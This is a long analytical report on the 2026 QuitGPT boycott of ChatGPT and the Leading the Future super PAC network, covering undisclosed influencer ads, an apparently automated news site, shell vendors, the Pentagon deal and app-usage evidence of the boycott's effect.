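In May 2026 the journalist Taylor Lorenz reported in *Wired* that Build American AI was paying social media influencers to promote American AI and present China's progress as a threat. Lorenz came across the campaign because she was offered money too, according to the newsletter Obsolete. Marketing agencies were offering deals such as $5,000 for one TikTok video. A staff member at SM4, the agency that ran the campaign, told her the aim was to shift public debate subtly, so that people would see Chinese AI as a risk to their safety and well-being.

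This is the best documented of the disputed methods, because Lorenz received an offer herself and a contractor explained its purpose. Critics also object to the lack of disclosure. The Tech Oversight Project's *ICYMI* (2026) called the videos "undisclosed influencer ads" and said the vendors had sought out "left-of-center" influencers. Paying people to promote a political opinion is ordinary advertising if the audience knows about the payment, but an undisclosed ad looks like a friend's opinion. Left-leaning viewers in particular might have reacted differently had they known who was behind the videos.

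An OpenAI spokesperson told *Wired* that the company had no corporate affiliation with LTF or Build American AI and had not funded them. The reply did not address Lorenz's account of the campaign itself.

### Acutus, a news site without reporters

A week before Lorenz's article, Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, published an investigation of a news site called The Wire by Acutus. The investigation began with an email from "Michael Chen", who claimed to be a reporter and asked Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode for a written interview about an AI bill in Tennessee. Johnston could find no such reporter.

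Acutus had published 94 articles in less than four months without naming any writers or editors. Johnston ran them all through Pangram, an AI-text detector, which classified 69 percent as fully AI-generated and another 28 percent as partly AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, but the site's code also suggested that it used AI. The code included a button for generating a story draft and a field of questions for an "AI interviewer". The operators published 42 of the articles even though the site's automated review had marked them as needing revision.

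The evidence that Acutus was largely automated is strong, but its connection to LTF was much more indirect. Only four posts on X linked to the site, and Patrick Hynes, who runs the public relations firm Novus Public Affairs, had written or shared two of them. Novus listed Targeted Victory, Moffatt's firm, as a client. Johnston wrote that LTF "may be" using Acutus, and Futurism called the link "not a smoking gun".

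In a statement quoted by Obsolete, LTF said it had not known about Acutus before the article and did not use it, but acknowledged that "a third-party vendor used it without our knowledge". LTF said it had stopped working with the vendor, which it did not name. The claims that LTF knew about the vendor's use of the site, or paid for the site itself, remain allegations.

LTF's explanation is plausible. Only about 15 percent of the articles were about AI. Many of the others favoured the drug industry, property groups or Republican Senate candidates, which fits a public relations firm serving several clients better than a site built for LTF. But the suspected route runs through the firm of one of LTF's own leaders, so LTF would have been well placed to find out what was happening. By August 2026 Acutus had published nothing since the story broke, according to Plagiarism Today's *AI-Generated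 News Site Tied to PR Firm* (2026).

### Two anonymous accounts on X

In June 2026, Lorenz and Johnston traced two anonymous X accounts to a vendor and connected them to Build American AI. The accounts seemed to be on opposite sides, as "Doomers are dumb" mocked people who worry about AI and "John Doomer" posed as one of them.

According to Obsolete, the second account posted a picture of an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911" two weeks before an attack on Sam Altman's property. People associated with LTF had blamed language of this kind for such attacks. If the network's vendor wrote the posts to discredit AI safety campaigners, LTF's allies were condemning rhetoric that the network had helped to produce.

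That accusation needs more proof than a link to a vendor. Someone at the vendor could have run the account as a private joke or without the client's approval, and LTF had already blamed a contractor in the Acutus case. QuitGPT calls the account a "false flag", though under a heading that describes its charges as alleged. Johnston also has a personal stake, since he says an anonymous account from the same political operation had targeted him earlier, but that does not make the technical evidence wrong. Two investigators concluded that the account was linked to Build American AI, but the claim that the group ordered the posts is still an allegation.

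### More than $30 million through new companies in Delaware

The last dispute concerns two intermediaries between the super PACs and their advertisements. When Campaign Legal Center complained to the FEC on May 5, 2026, Think Big had reported paying 96.8 percent of its spending, about $6.5 million, to Lantern Production Consultants LLC. American Mission had paid 94.4 percent of its spending, about $4.1 million, to Summit Ridge Media Group LLC. Both companies registered in Delaware on October 30, 2025, and gave the address of a mail centre in Nevada. Neither had a website, and their only known clients were committees that LTF had funded.

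Those facts come mostly from the committees' own reports and from company records, so the payments are not in doubt. The watchdog alleges that the two companies are shells. Together they supposedly provided polling, research, television advertising, text messages and several kinds of consulting within weeks of being founded. Campaign Legal Center thinks other firms did the work and that the super PACs broke the law by not naming them.

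The law is less clear than the watchdog suggests. In a 1983 opinion about Walter Mondale's presidential campaign, the FEC decided that a committee need not list the subcontractors its vendor pays. It relied on three facts: the vendor was a separate business, had negotiated its contract at arm's length and expected to have other clients. The case that Lantern and Summit expected other clients looks weak. The evidence on the other two points is circumstantial, and the watchdog concedes in its complaint that public records do not show whether either company has its own officers or employees.

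The FEC has acted against campaigns that used a vendor to hide a payment, such as Michele Bachmann's presidential campaign, which paid an Iowa state senator through one of its contractors. But in 2022 three commissioners voted to dismiss a complaint about MAGA PAC, partly because they thought a committee had to name subcontractors only when the vendor was a mere conduit. If the FEC takes that view again, Campaign Legal Center will have to show that Lantern and Summit did little except pass the money on.

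Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests that vendors may have wanted the secrecy to avoid public criticism for helping the AI industry, or because they feared losing work from politicians who expect them to serve only one party. Neither reason would excuse a breach of the reporting rules. Secrecy also makes it harder to check whether a super PAC and a candidate share a vendor, which is one way they might illegally coordinate.

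The payments continued after the complaint. By late October 2026 the network had sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis for The Intercept. LTF did not respond to The Intercept's request for comment.

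## How QuitGPT began and what its numbers count

Journalists and watchdogs uncovered most of Leading the Future's methods after the ChatGPT boycott had begun. QuitGPT's organisers started with the Brockmans' other gift, the $25 million to MAGA Inc. They felt it "should have been a huge story", as they recalled in *Raving Against the Machine*, and began telling their friends, who said they would just switch to another chatbot. The organisers then posted about the gift on Instagram, and their first post got 20 million views.

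The campaign's website was online by February 3, 2026, a month after the gift became public. The New Arab's *AI, ethics, and global conflict* (2026) dates the movement's rise to the start of January. That is probably too early for a public campaign, since journalists found the gift only on January 2.

QuitGPT's early site described its organisers as "a group of democracy activists" who feared that AI companies were helping authoritarianism grow in the United States. Two weeks later the site added that some of them had spoken out publicly and others were anonymous. They may have had good reason for caution, because they say hackers have taken the website down three or four times. But the anonymity makes it hard for outsiders to check who runs the campaign and who pays for it.

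### Why the organisers chose ChatGPT

QuitGPT's organisers said they targeted OpenAI rather than another large AI company mainly because of money. In February they told visitors to their site that "OpenAI execs are Trump's biggest donors" and that OpenAI had given Trump 26 times as much as any other major AI company. That multiple is correct only if the Brockmans' $25 million and Sam Altman's $1 million for Trump's inauguration both count as the company's money. The organisers also put OpenAI's spending against state AI laws at $50 million, which includes the second $25 million that the Brockmans never paid to LTF.

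Further down the page, the organisers correctly explained that the couple had given more than anyone else in MAGA Inc.'s latest report, but that Crypto.com had given more over the whole of 2025. A visitor who read only the slogan would still have been misled.

The other early complaint concerned ICE, the immigration agency. Its parent department uses OpenAI's GPT-4 in an "AI-Assisted Resume Screening Tool" to assess ICE job applicants, according to Townhall, a conservative news site that cited the trade publication FedScoop. OpenAI cannot answer this complaint by pointing out that its executives' donations are personal, because it concerns the company's own technology. The complaint is fairly narrow, though, because the tool sorts job applications and does not choose whom to detain. Someone who wants ICE to shrink could reasonably object to software that helps it hire, but the slogans about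 "ICE enablers" suggest a closer involvement.

The Dutch historian Rutger Bregman, who became the campaign's best-known advocate in Europe, argued that ChatGPT was easy to give up because switching to another chatbot takes ten seconds and the alternatives are at least as good. His summary was "Greg Brockman bet $25 million that you wouldn't care," according to *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

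### How the boycott was supposed to work

The organisers thought ChatGPT's lead was fragile. On the February site, QuitGPT argued that the chatbot was losing market share and that OpenAI was losing three times as much money as it earned. It described ChatGPT's users as mostly young and progressive, and often unaware of the alternatives. The organisers hoped that losing enough of these users would "push OpenAI over the edge" and make other chief executives "think twice before they get in bed with Trump".

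Those are two separate goals, and the second is much easier to reach. Other executives might become more cautious about political gifts if they saw that one had embarrassed OpenAI, even if the company's finances barely changed. Making OpenAI fail would be far harder, because a company with such large losses depends more on its investors than on its subscribers, and it loses no subscription revenue when someone deletes a free account. The boycott would have to hurt OpenAI mainly by making investors doubt that it would keep growing.

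In *Quit ChatGPT*, an article for The Guardian, Bregman (2026) argued that the great boycotts of the past worked because choosing another brand of coffee or beer "was something anyone could do on a Tuesday afternoon", and that they did not need millions of heroic activists. He noted that OpenAI was on course to lose $14 billion in 2026. According to the article's subtitle, readers' subscriptions were bankrolling authoritarianism. This is true only indirectly, because the fee goes to OpenAI and reaches politics only if it makes the company's executives richer and they choose to donate.

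The organisers like to quote Bregman's rule that the best boycotts "are narrow, and they are easy", and believe that theirs fits it. It was easy, and it was narrow in targeting one product, but the February site also blamed OpenAI for users' psychosis and emotional dependence, planned advertisements, the environmental impact of data centres and abandoning its non-profit mission. So many complaints attract more supporters but make it harder to know what OpenAI would have to do to win them back.

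The actor Mark Ruffalo shared the campaign on social media and presented leaving ChatGPT as a moral choice. Tom's Guide's *QuitGPT is going viral* gives his support part of the credit for the wider attention. Scott Galloway, a marketing professor with a large podcast audience, already had his own campaign, Resist and Unsubscribe. QuitGPT's organisers say he refocused the whole campaign on ChatGPT, partly because of them. They also count former congressman Jamaal Bowman and former New York mayor Bill de Blasio among their supporters.

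The campaign has also worked at universities. The organisers recalled that one person at Edinburgh collected 500 signatures asking the university to cancel an OpenAI contract worth more than a million dollars a year. Losing that contract would cost OpenAI as much revenue as thousands of individual cancellations.

### The Pentagon deal

In late February 2026 the campaign gained a second cause: OpenAI's agreement to put its models on the Defense Department's classified network. The department had wanted unrestricted access to the AI systems of Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude. Anthropic wanted legal guarantees that the government would not use its systems for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the department's terms. Altman announced OpenAI's agreement hours after those talks failed.

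Farrant (2026), in *'Cancel ChatGPT'*, quoted QuitGPT's response, which accused Altman of taking a "corrupt deal" that let the Pentagon use OpenAI's technology for "killer robots and mass surveillance". Altman had written that the department showed "a deep respect for safety", and OpenAI pointed to technical safeguards in the contract. QuitGPT based this accusation on the phrase "any lawful purpose", which leaves the limits to the law but does not show that the Pentagon planned either use. The worry was still reasonable, because the government had just refused to give Anthropic guarantees on these two points.

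The campaign was already large before the deal, but it grew much faster afterward. A reader's comment under *Bregman makes a strong case for boycotting Chat GPT* gives a total of 1.2 million while Anthropic's decision was still pending. By March 2 the campaign's figure was 1.5 million, according to Farrant. FOX 4's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) put it at more than 2.5 million later that week, after demonstrators gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters on March 3. So the total rose by about half a million in the last two weeks before the deal, then about 1.3 million in roughly ten days.

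Some accounts then treated the deal as the cause of the whole boycott. OECD's *Public Boycott of OpenAI After Pentagon AI Deal* (2026), an AI-generated entry in a database of AI incidents, describes more than 1.5 million people as protesting against the agreement, although QuitGPT had counted most of them before the agreement existed. Neither Farrant nor FOX 4 mentioned the Brockmans.

Until late February, QuitGPT was a campaign about donations and ICE. Many of those who joined later may never have heard of MAGA Inc., so the totals from March onwards cannot measure how many people objected to Brockman's politics.

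The organisers' demands changed too. In February they promised to stop promoting the boycott once OpenAI's executives committed to end "all donations to Trump, Republicans, and their Big Tech SuperPAC". In *Raving Against the Machine* they no longer mentioned Republicans in general, but added that OpenAI must refuse to let its AI be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous weapons. They also wanted proof that the company had kept its word. OpenAI's executives could have met the original demand by changing only their own political giving, but the new ones also require changes to OpenAI's business with the government.

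The military complaint also fits the campaign's advice less well than the original one did. QuitGPT recommended small, privacy-minded services such as Confer, Alpine and Lumo, but it also suggested Claude and Google's Gemini. Anthropic, which makes Claude, had held a $200 million Defense Department contract since the previous July. Farrant described Anthropic as the last major AI company not yet supplying a new internal military network, which implies that Google already was. Moving to Gemini therefore made sense for people angry about Brockman's gift, but not for those who wanted nothing to do with the military.

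### What the counter counted

QuitGPT's website displays a running total, and journalists have described the people in it in very different ways.

| Date in 2026 | Figure | Description | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-February | about 17,000 | Pledges signed on the website | TechRadar |
| Mid-February | 700,000 | Users committed to the boycott | Tom's Guide |
| Late February | 1.2 million | People who had joined | Comment on the Effective Altruism Forum |
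| March 2 | 1.5 million | People who cancelled, shared messages or signed up | Farrant |
| Early March | 2.5 million | People who cancelled, pledged to stop or shared the news | FOX 4 |
| April 22 | more than 4 million | People who signed the petition | The New Arab |
| June 10 | 4 million | People who had "taken action" | Caswell |

The June figure is the latest with a clear date. In *Raving Against the Machine*, the organisers gave a higher figure of four and a half million people, who they said had joined "through social media and the petition".

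The two mid-February figures differ so much because they count different things. If 17,000 people had signed pledges when the counter stood at 700,000, only about one in forty of those counted had signed. The figures may be a few days apart, but that cannot explain such a large gap. Tom's Guide also reported both kinds of figure together, with "tens of thousands" signed up and 700,000 on the site.

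The website's wording explains most of the difference. At the start of February, QuitGPT presented its total as people who "have joined the boycott". By February 17, it had changed this to people who "have taken action as part of the boycott", which a footnote defined as sharing something on social media or joining on the website. TechRounder's *QuitGPT Is Turning OpenAI Into A Trust Referendum and ChatGPT Cancellation* noted that when the total reached 2.5 million, the site called it an estimate from "website signatures, share counts on social media, and credible app usage data". Caswell found the same explanation in June.

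The first change was probably an attempt to be more accurate, since a person who shares a post has not necessarily joined anything. But the later explanation added app data as a source, and the organisers did not publish a breakdown. Some of the increase between February and March could therefore come from a wider definition.

Each component of the total also measures something different. A signature is close to a pledge, which the signer may never carry out. Shares count acts rather than people, so someone who signed the petition and shared three posts could be counted four times, even if they had never used ChatGPT. App data can suggest how many people removed ChatGPT from their phones, but not how many did so because of QuitGPT or how many cancelled a paid subscription, since a person can delete the app and keep paying. The combined total is a rough and generous measure of the campaign's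 reach.

In *Raving Against the Machine*, an interview published by Psst.org, the organisers estimated that they had directly caused more than 200,000 cancellations, or about one for every 22 people in their total. Psst.org had not verified that estimate either. Yet in its introduction to the interview, Psst.org credits the campaign with getting more than four million people to cancel their subscriptions, about twenty times the organisers' estimate.

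The New Arab made a similar mistake when it said all four million had signed the petition. VU Amsterdam's *The growing popularity of the Boycot ChatGPT campaign* (2026), an interview with Bregman, describes "millions of people" responding to a call to stop using ChatGPT. QuitGPT's organisers have encouraged this confusion by saying on the website of their second campaign that the boycott "inspired millions of people to delete ChatGPT".

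The 700,000 figure has caused a different problem, because it dates from February but was later presented as new. The June 17 headline in Everything PR News implied that the campaign had just reached that number, which was far too low for a count of participants by then. Caswell had reported four million a week earlier. The outlet revised the article on November 16. *Does ChatGPT Donate to Trump?* (2026) now gives the February date and adds the 2.5 million from early March, but not the four million. It still calls the 700,000 "pledges", although the number of pledges in February was far lower.

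### Bleeding the Future

QuitGPT's organisers also run a campaign called Bleeding the Future, which tries to make LTF's support embarrassing for politicians. In an April 15 letter, a watchdog group and 13 other organisations had already asked several House Democrats to disavow LTF's endorsements. Tech Oversight Project's *Disavow Support from Trump-Backed AI Super PACs* (2026) named Representatives Clarke, Gottheimer, Gomez, Liccardo and Subramanyam among them. The groups objected to LTF's links with the Trump administration and to its support for overriding state AI laws, including laws that protect children.

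Bleeding the Future asks anyone who holds or seeks office for a broader promise. QuitGPT uses its sign-up form, Action Network's *No AI money in politics*, to ask supporters to tell politicians to "reject all funding" from LTF and publicly condemn its attempts to weaken laws that protect Americans from AI. The form puts LTF's size at $140 million, the figure LTF announced in April, while the summary shown with links to the form says $200 million. Both figures are far above the total in LTF's FEC reports.

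By mid-September 2026 the campaign had a coalition of more than 50 organisations, including Indivisible, the Sunrise Movement and End Citizens United. At least five politicians had taken the pledge:

- Ed Markey, a senator from Massachusetts
- Greg Casar, a representative from Texas
- Pat Ryan, a representative from New York
- Angela Gonzales-Torres, a House candidate in California
- Tom Perriello, a House candidate in Virginia

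These supporters are easier to assess than the boycott's because the website lists their names. All five politicians are Democrats, and not all of them gave up much by signing. Gonzales-Torres was running for Jimmy Gomez's seat, and LTF had endorsed Gomez, so it was unlikely to help her anyway. Casar's signature probably carried more weight because he chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. In August he told MS NOW that LTF would soon be "as toxic as AIPAC is today", according to Common Dreams, a progressive news site. He accepted that refusing such support could cost Democrats money, but thought it would help them win voters.

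The pledge has a legal weakness. Super PACs cannot give money to candidates' campaigns, so a federal candidate has no LTF donation to refuse. Candidates also cannot stop an independent group from buying advertisements. They can turn down an endorsement and criticise the group in public, which might matter in a Democratic primary, where voters may dislike a link to a large Trump donor. The link is less likely to worry the Republicans who benefit from half of the LTF network's spending, and whose voters may see it as a recommendation.

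## Whether the boycott hurt ChatGPT

ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, according to OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026). QuitGPT had collected 17,000 pledges by the middle of that month, or one for every 53,000 users. The campaign's counter showed 700,000 participants at about the same time, or one for every 1,300 users, and the campaign claimed 2.5 million in early March, or one for every 360. The last two figures overstate participation because the counter also includes posts shared on social media.

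A boycott can still hurt a company if paying users leave. OpenAI had just over 50 million consumer subscribers at the time. QuitGPT claimed on its website in early March that 1.5 million people had cancelled paid subscriptions, according to MediaPost's *#QuitGPT Is A Real Protest*, a commentary by someone who had just cancelled a $20 plan. OpenAI would have lost $30 million a month if all the cancellations were real and each cost it $20 a month. The company put its revenue at $2 billion a month at the end of March (OpenAI, 2026).

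| | 1.5 million cancellations (website, March) | 200,000 cancellations (organisers' later estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of 50 million consumer subscribers | 3% | 0.4% |
| Lost revenue per month at $20 each | $30 million | $4 million |
| Share of OpenAI's monthly revenue | 1.5% | 0.2% |

The larger claim, of 1.5 million cancellations, is doubtful. Days earlier, QuitGPT had used 1.5 million as its total for everyone who had cancelled, signed up or shared a message, so someone may have misreported that total as cancellations. The organisers' later figure is also unverified.

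Businesses supplied more than 40 percent of OpenAI's revenue, so consumers brought in at most $1.2 billion a month. A loss of $30 million would be about 2.5 percent of that. This would be unwelcome, but it would not cause the company to collapse, which is what QuitGPT had hoped for in February.

The organisers also told Psst.org, in *Raving Against the Machine*, that their 200,000 cancellations had reduced OpenAI's "market cap" by $1.5 billion. OpenAI has no stock market price, so this figure must be a calculation. At $240 a year each, 200,000 subscriptions bring in $48 million a year. Investors were then valuing OpenAI at roughly 30 times its annual revenue, which would make those subscriptions worth a little over $1.4 billion. If the organisers got their figure this way, it is an estimate of what the subscriptions might have been worth to investors and doesn't show that any investor paid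 less.

Investors did not pay less for OpenAI shares during the protests. On February 27, OpenAI announced $110 billion of new investment at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. By March 31, after the worst month of the protests, the round had grown to $122 billion and the valuation was $852 billion including the new money, which is still $730 billion without it. Late investors in a funding round usually get the terms already agreed, so the unchanged price is weak evidence that the boycott did no harm, but they did put in another $12 billion.

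### The jump in app removals

Sensor Tower is a firm that estimates how many people download, use and delete apps. Using its estimates, Lee (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* that US removals of the ChatGPT app rose 295 percent on February 28, to almost four times the previous day's number. (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) From February 28 to March 3, removals averaged three times their level in the previous 30 days.

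Sensor Tower published these percentages without the number of removals behind them, so they do not show how many users, let alone subscribers, ChatGPT lost. QuitGPT's organisers put the increase at almost 600 percent, about twice Sensor Tower's highest published figure.

Daily use changed much less. The number of Americans using ChatGPT fell 13 percent on Saturday, February 28, and another 5 percent on Sunday, but many people use chatbots mainly for work or school, so some drop is expected on a weekend. Compared with the previous week, the number fell only 2 percent. Worldwide daily use rose 3 percent on Monday.

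The anger was nonetheless real. One-star reviews in Apple's app store rose 775 percent on Saturday, February 28, and doubled on Sunday, and ChatGPT received more than 5,000 of them on March 2. People kept deleting the app after that weekend. *State of AI 2026*, a later Sensor Tower analysis (Huang, 2026), found that American removals peaked in the week of March 9 to 15, at roughly 200 percent above average.

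Anthropic's Claude gained most visibly, rising from 124th in Apple's American app store on January 28 to first on February 28. Huang found that Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from March 1 to 5, and that many people who removed ChatGPT appeared to switch to Claude. ChatGPT then retook the lead and kept it, though by a narrower margin than before March. Lee estimated that ChatGPT's mobile audience was still 60 times as large as Claude's at the beginning of March.

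Unlike app data, card data can show who pays for a chatbot. Indagari, which analyses anonymised card transactions from about 28 million American consumers, found that the number of people paying for Claude grew roughly 75 percent between January and mid-May, according to The Next Web's *Claude is winning over paying consumers in a market ChatGPT has owned* (2026). Sign-ups spiked in March, and the growth continued afterwards. This is good evidence that Claude kept gaining customers, but weaker evidence that ChatGPT lost customers, since some people pay for both and others had never paid for a chatbot before.

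OpenAI published no cancellation figures for March. It reported "more than 50 million" consumer subscribers on February 27 and "over 50 million" on March 31. These figures are consistent with modest growth, no change or a small loss.

### A decline that started earlier

ChatGPT's position against its rivals was weakening months before the Brockmans' donations became public. Fortune (2026), citing the web traffic firm Similarweb, reported on February 5 that visits to ChatGPT's site had fallen 5.6 percent in December 2025, while visits to Google's Gemini rose 28 percent. ChatGPT's traffic recovered in January but stayed below its October peak.

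Apptopia, another firm that estimates app use, tracks how daily users divide among the seven largest chatbot apps. In the United States, ChatGPT's share fell from 57 percent in August 2025 to 42 percent in February 2026, according to Apptopia's *Gen AI Chatbots* (2026). Gemini's share roughly doubled over the same months. The firm's monthly figures for early 2026 cover both the donation phase of the boycott and the Pentagon phase:

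| Month in 2026 | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 45.3% | about 25% | 1.5% |
| February | 42% | about 25% | nearly 4% |
| March | 38.7% | about 25% | 10% |
| April | 38.1% | about 25% | 13.1% |

ChatGPT's share fell by an average of 2.3 percentage points a month from August to January, then by 3.3 points in both February and March. Almost all of February's loss came before the Pentagon deal, and March's came after it. The decline therefore sped up by about one point a month when the boycott began, but not again when removals tripled. By April the share had almost levelled off.

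That extra point is a reasonable upper limit on how much American share ChatGPT could have lost because of QuitGPT's February campaign. The true effect was probably smaller, because Anthropic was improving Claude and advertising it heavily at the same time.

Claude's six-point gain in March was also about twice ChatGPT's loss. Some of the rest came from Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, which lost almost two points, and some from people new to these apps. Apptopia estimated in its April edition that the whole market had grown 5 percent from February to March. Combined with the shares above, that implies ChatGPT had about 3 percent fewer American daily users in March than in February. Its downloads rose 8 percent in the same month, so it was still attracting people while losing others.

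The two app analytics firms disagree about why Claude rose. Sensor Tower links the surge to Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms. Apptopia thinks it was "largely a case of product advancement and app install campaigns", because Claude's downloads had been climbing since late January. They can both be partly right, since a steady climb explains how Claude got near the top of the charts but not why ChatGPT removals quadrupled overnight.

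### ChatGPT's growth since the spring

ChatGPT kept growing worldwide despite any losses from the boycott. In May 2026 its mobile app became the fastest ever to reach one billion monthly users, according to Huang. By the end of that month, ChatGPT had more than 1.1 billion across all platforms, compared with 245 million for Claude, according to Tech Newsday's *ChatGPT falls below 50% market share, Gemini and Claude gain ground* (2026). ChatGPT's market share fell even as it gained users, which can happen when the overall market grows faster than the product.

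OpenAI announced 1.2 billion weekly users in September, a third more than in February. The increase of 300 million is more than 60 times the highest total QuitGPT has claimed. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the weekly figure was still about 1.2 billion in early December.

Faisal also reports that ChatGPT had passed 100 million paying subscribers, including those on business plans. The February figure of 50 million counted only consumers. Adding the more than 9 million paying business users OpenAI had that month gives a fairer starting point of about 59 million, which means the paid total grew by around 70 percent in nine months.

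These totals are worldwide, but QuitGPT is mainly an American campaign, so growth in India or Brazil could hide a lasting loss in California. Apptopia's figures for April suggest a continuing loss in the United States. The whole market shrank by 1.5 percent that month and ChatGPT's share of it also fell, which implies that ChatGPT had about 3 percent fewer American daily users than in March. But that audience had been shrinking since late 2025, so the April fall alone is not evidence of a boycott effect.

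Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026) said in April that OpenAI had missed several monthly sales targets early in the year and still had trouble keeping subscribers. Any effect of the boycott should show up in this period, but *The Wall Street Journal*, whose reporting Bloomberg was summarising, attributed the missed sales to Anthropic's gains in coding and among businesses. The Standard's *OpenAI falls short of revenue and user targets*, citing the same report, noted that ChatGPT's growth had already slowed towards the end of 2025.

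Sales then recovered sharply. Annualised revenue, which projects a recent period's sales over a full year, was $24 billion in March and more than $40 billion in the third quarter. The *Financial Times* credited the July release of GPT-5.6 with "jolting" the business after a slow start to the year, in a passage quoted by Willison, in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. Between March and the end of September, OpenAI's monthly revenue grew by $30 million about every two and a half days, so even the largest claimed loss from the boycott would have delayed that growth by less than a week.

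OpenAI's revenue growth has since stalled. The company ended November with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and 20 percent below its internal target, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*. It was also struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, even after lowering the amount and valuation it sought. Insiders told the *Journal* that customers had not increased their spending, as Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*.

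Cancellations from the boycott would account for only a small part of OpenAI's 20 percent shortfall, which implies a target of about $62.5 billion and a gap of $12.5 billion. The claimed 1.5 million cancellations would be worth $360 million a year, or 3 percent of the gap, and the organisers' own figure of 200,000 would be worth less than half a percent. Forlini points instead to the poor reception of GPT-6.2 and to strong competition from Anthropic, Google and Amazon.

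### Why the data cannot isolate the donations

At least five things could have made people leave ChatGPT in early 2026: the Brockmans' donations, the Pentagon deal, advertisements in the chatbot, disappointment with OpenAI's models, and better rivals. They overlapped, and some people will have had several reasons.

The Pentagon deal is the most likely cause of the jump in removals, because the timing matches to the day, while the donations had already been public for eight weeks. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) blamed the deal for the damage to ChatGPT's reputation, as did Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*.

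Sensor Tower found that removals in the days after the deal were three times as high as in the 30 days from January 28 to February 27. QuitGPT spent almost all of that 30-day period campaigning about the donations and ICE. OpenAI also expected January and February to be its two best months ever for new subscribers. That forecast counts only people who joined, so many others could have cancelled, but it is hard to reconcile with a boycott that was deterring large numbers of people from subscribing.

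But the donations may have made the later reaction to the Pentagon deal worse. QuitGPT already had a large following by then, and its organisers say they helped to publicise the deal. Some people who deleted ChatGPT that weekend had presumably heard about the $25 million and put up with it until the deal gave them a second reason to leave. The data would not distinguish them from people who had never heard of Greg Brockman.

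The effect of advertising on ChatGPT use is harder to assess because OpenAI began testing ads in early 2026, at almost the same time as the boycott, and none of the trackers separates users who saw ads from those who did not. The advertising pilot reached annualised revenue of more than $100 million in under six weeks. That is over $8 million a month, or twice the monthly revenue that the organisers' 200,000 cancellations would have cost OpenAI.

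Anthropic and OpenAI also increased their advertising. Sensor Tower estimates that Anthropic spent almost 13 times as much in the first quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, and OpenAI at least nine times as much. Anthropic had also added a feature to Claude that imports a user's saved details from another chatbot, which makes switching easier whether or not the user's reason is political.

Nobody has published a study that isolates the effect of the donations on cancellations. Such a study would need a factor that varied with the donations but not with the other possible causes. OpenAI could compare cancellations in January and early February with those in earlier months, or ask departing subscribers for their reasons and publish the answers. An outside researcher with card-spending data could compare cancellations in Democratic and Republican areas in the weeks between the first news of the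 gift and the Pentagon deal.

### What research on earlier boycotts found

The closest precedent is the 2020 boycott of Goya Foods, a large American seller of Latin American food. In July of that year, its chief executive praised Trump at the White House. Critics called for a boycott, and Trump's supporters called for a "buycott", in which people buy a product to support its maker. *Spilling the Beans on Political Consumerism* (Liaukonytė, Tuchman and Zhu, 2023), a paper in the journal *Marketing Science*, used household purchase records to measure the effect on sales. Calls for the boycott dominated social media, yet Goya's sales rose by 22 percent. The increase came disproportionately from heavily Republican counties and disappeared within three weeks.

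The Goya case suggests that online attention is a poor measure of a boycott's effect, but it is an imperfect guide to ChatGPT. Shoppers choose which beans to buy every week and can return to a brand out of habit. A ChatGPT subscription renews automatically, so customers tend to stay until they cancel, and after that they have to make an effort to return. If QuitGPT did cause cancellations, they may therefore have lasted longer than three weeks.

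Boycotts can reduce sales. Many Americans called for a boycott of French wine in 2003, when France opposed the invasion of Iraq. *Consumer Boycotts* (Chavis and Leslie, 2009) used weekly store data to estimate that the boycott cut French wine sales by 26 percent at its peak and by 13 percent over six months. This effect is far larger than any in ChatGPT's usage data.

Ashenfelter, Ciccarella and Shatz (2007) studied the same boycott in *French Wine and the U.S. Boycott of 2003* but found no effect after accounting for French wine's existing decline in popularity and the drop in its sales after every winter holiday season. Similarly, anyone who measures ChatGPT's American share only from February onwards will attribute to QuitGPT a decline that began the previous year.

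Boycotts may influence companies more through publicity than through lost sales. *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism* (King, 2008) studied boycotts of American companies between 1990 and 2005. It found that companies were more likely to concede when the boycott attracted a lot of media attention and when their reputation had already been declining. OpenAI met both conditions in March 2026, so on this evidence QuitGPT could have had some influence without visibly reducing revenue.

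### Whether pressure changed OpenAI's behaviour

QuitGPT's organisers make a similar argument. When asked in *Raving Against the Machine* what they had concretely achieved, they cited cancellations but also claimed that public and employee pressure affects "the direction of these companies". As their main example, they said Sam Altman had admitted at a staff meeting that he had handled the Pentagon deal badly.

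Altman said much the same in public. "We shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday," he wrote, according to eWeek's *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge 295% After OpenAI Accepts Pentagon Contract*. He announced that OpenAI would amend the contract to say its systems would not be used for domestic surveillance of Americans. He also called the government's exclusion of Anthropic a "very bad decision".

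The amendment was a real concession on one of QuitGPT's demands, and it came quickly. MediaPost's commentator had thought Altman would "almost certainly not" listen to people who cancelled. The amendment suggests that he was listening to someone, but it is impossible to say how much QuitGPT contributed, because users, reporters and OpenAI's own employees were objecting to the deal at the same time, and Anthropic was profiting from its refusal to sign a similar one.

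The concession also had nothing to do with political money. QuitGPT originally demanded that OpenAI executives stop giving to Trump or to super PACs, and none has promised to do so. Brockman did decide against paying Leading the Future a second time, but the evidence suggests that this was mainly because of OpenAI's staff. The organisers hope to be "a catalyst" for those employees, an influence that can't be measured by downloads or revenue.

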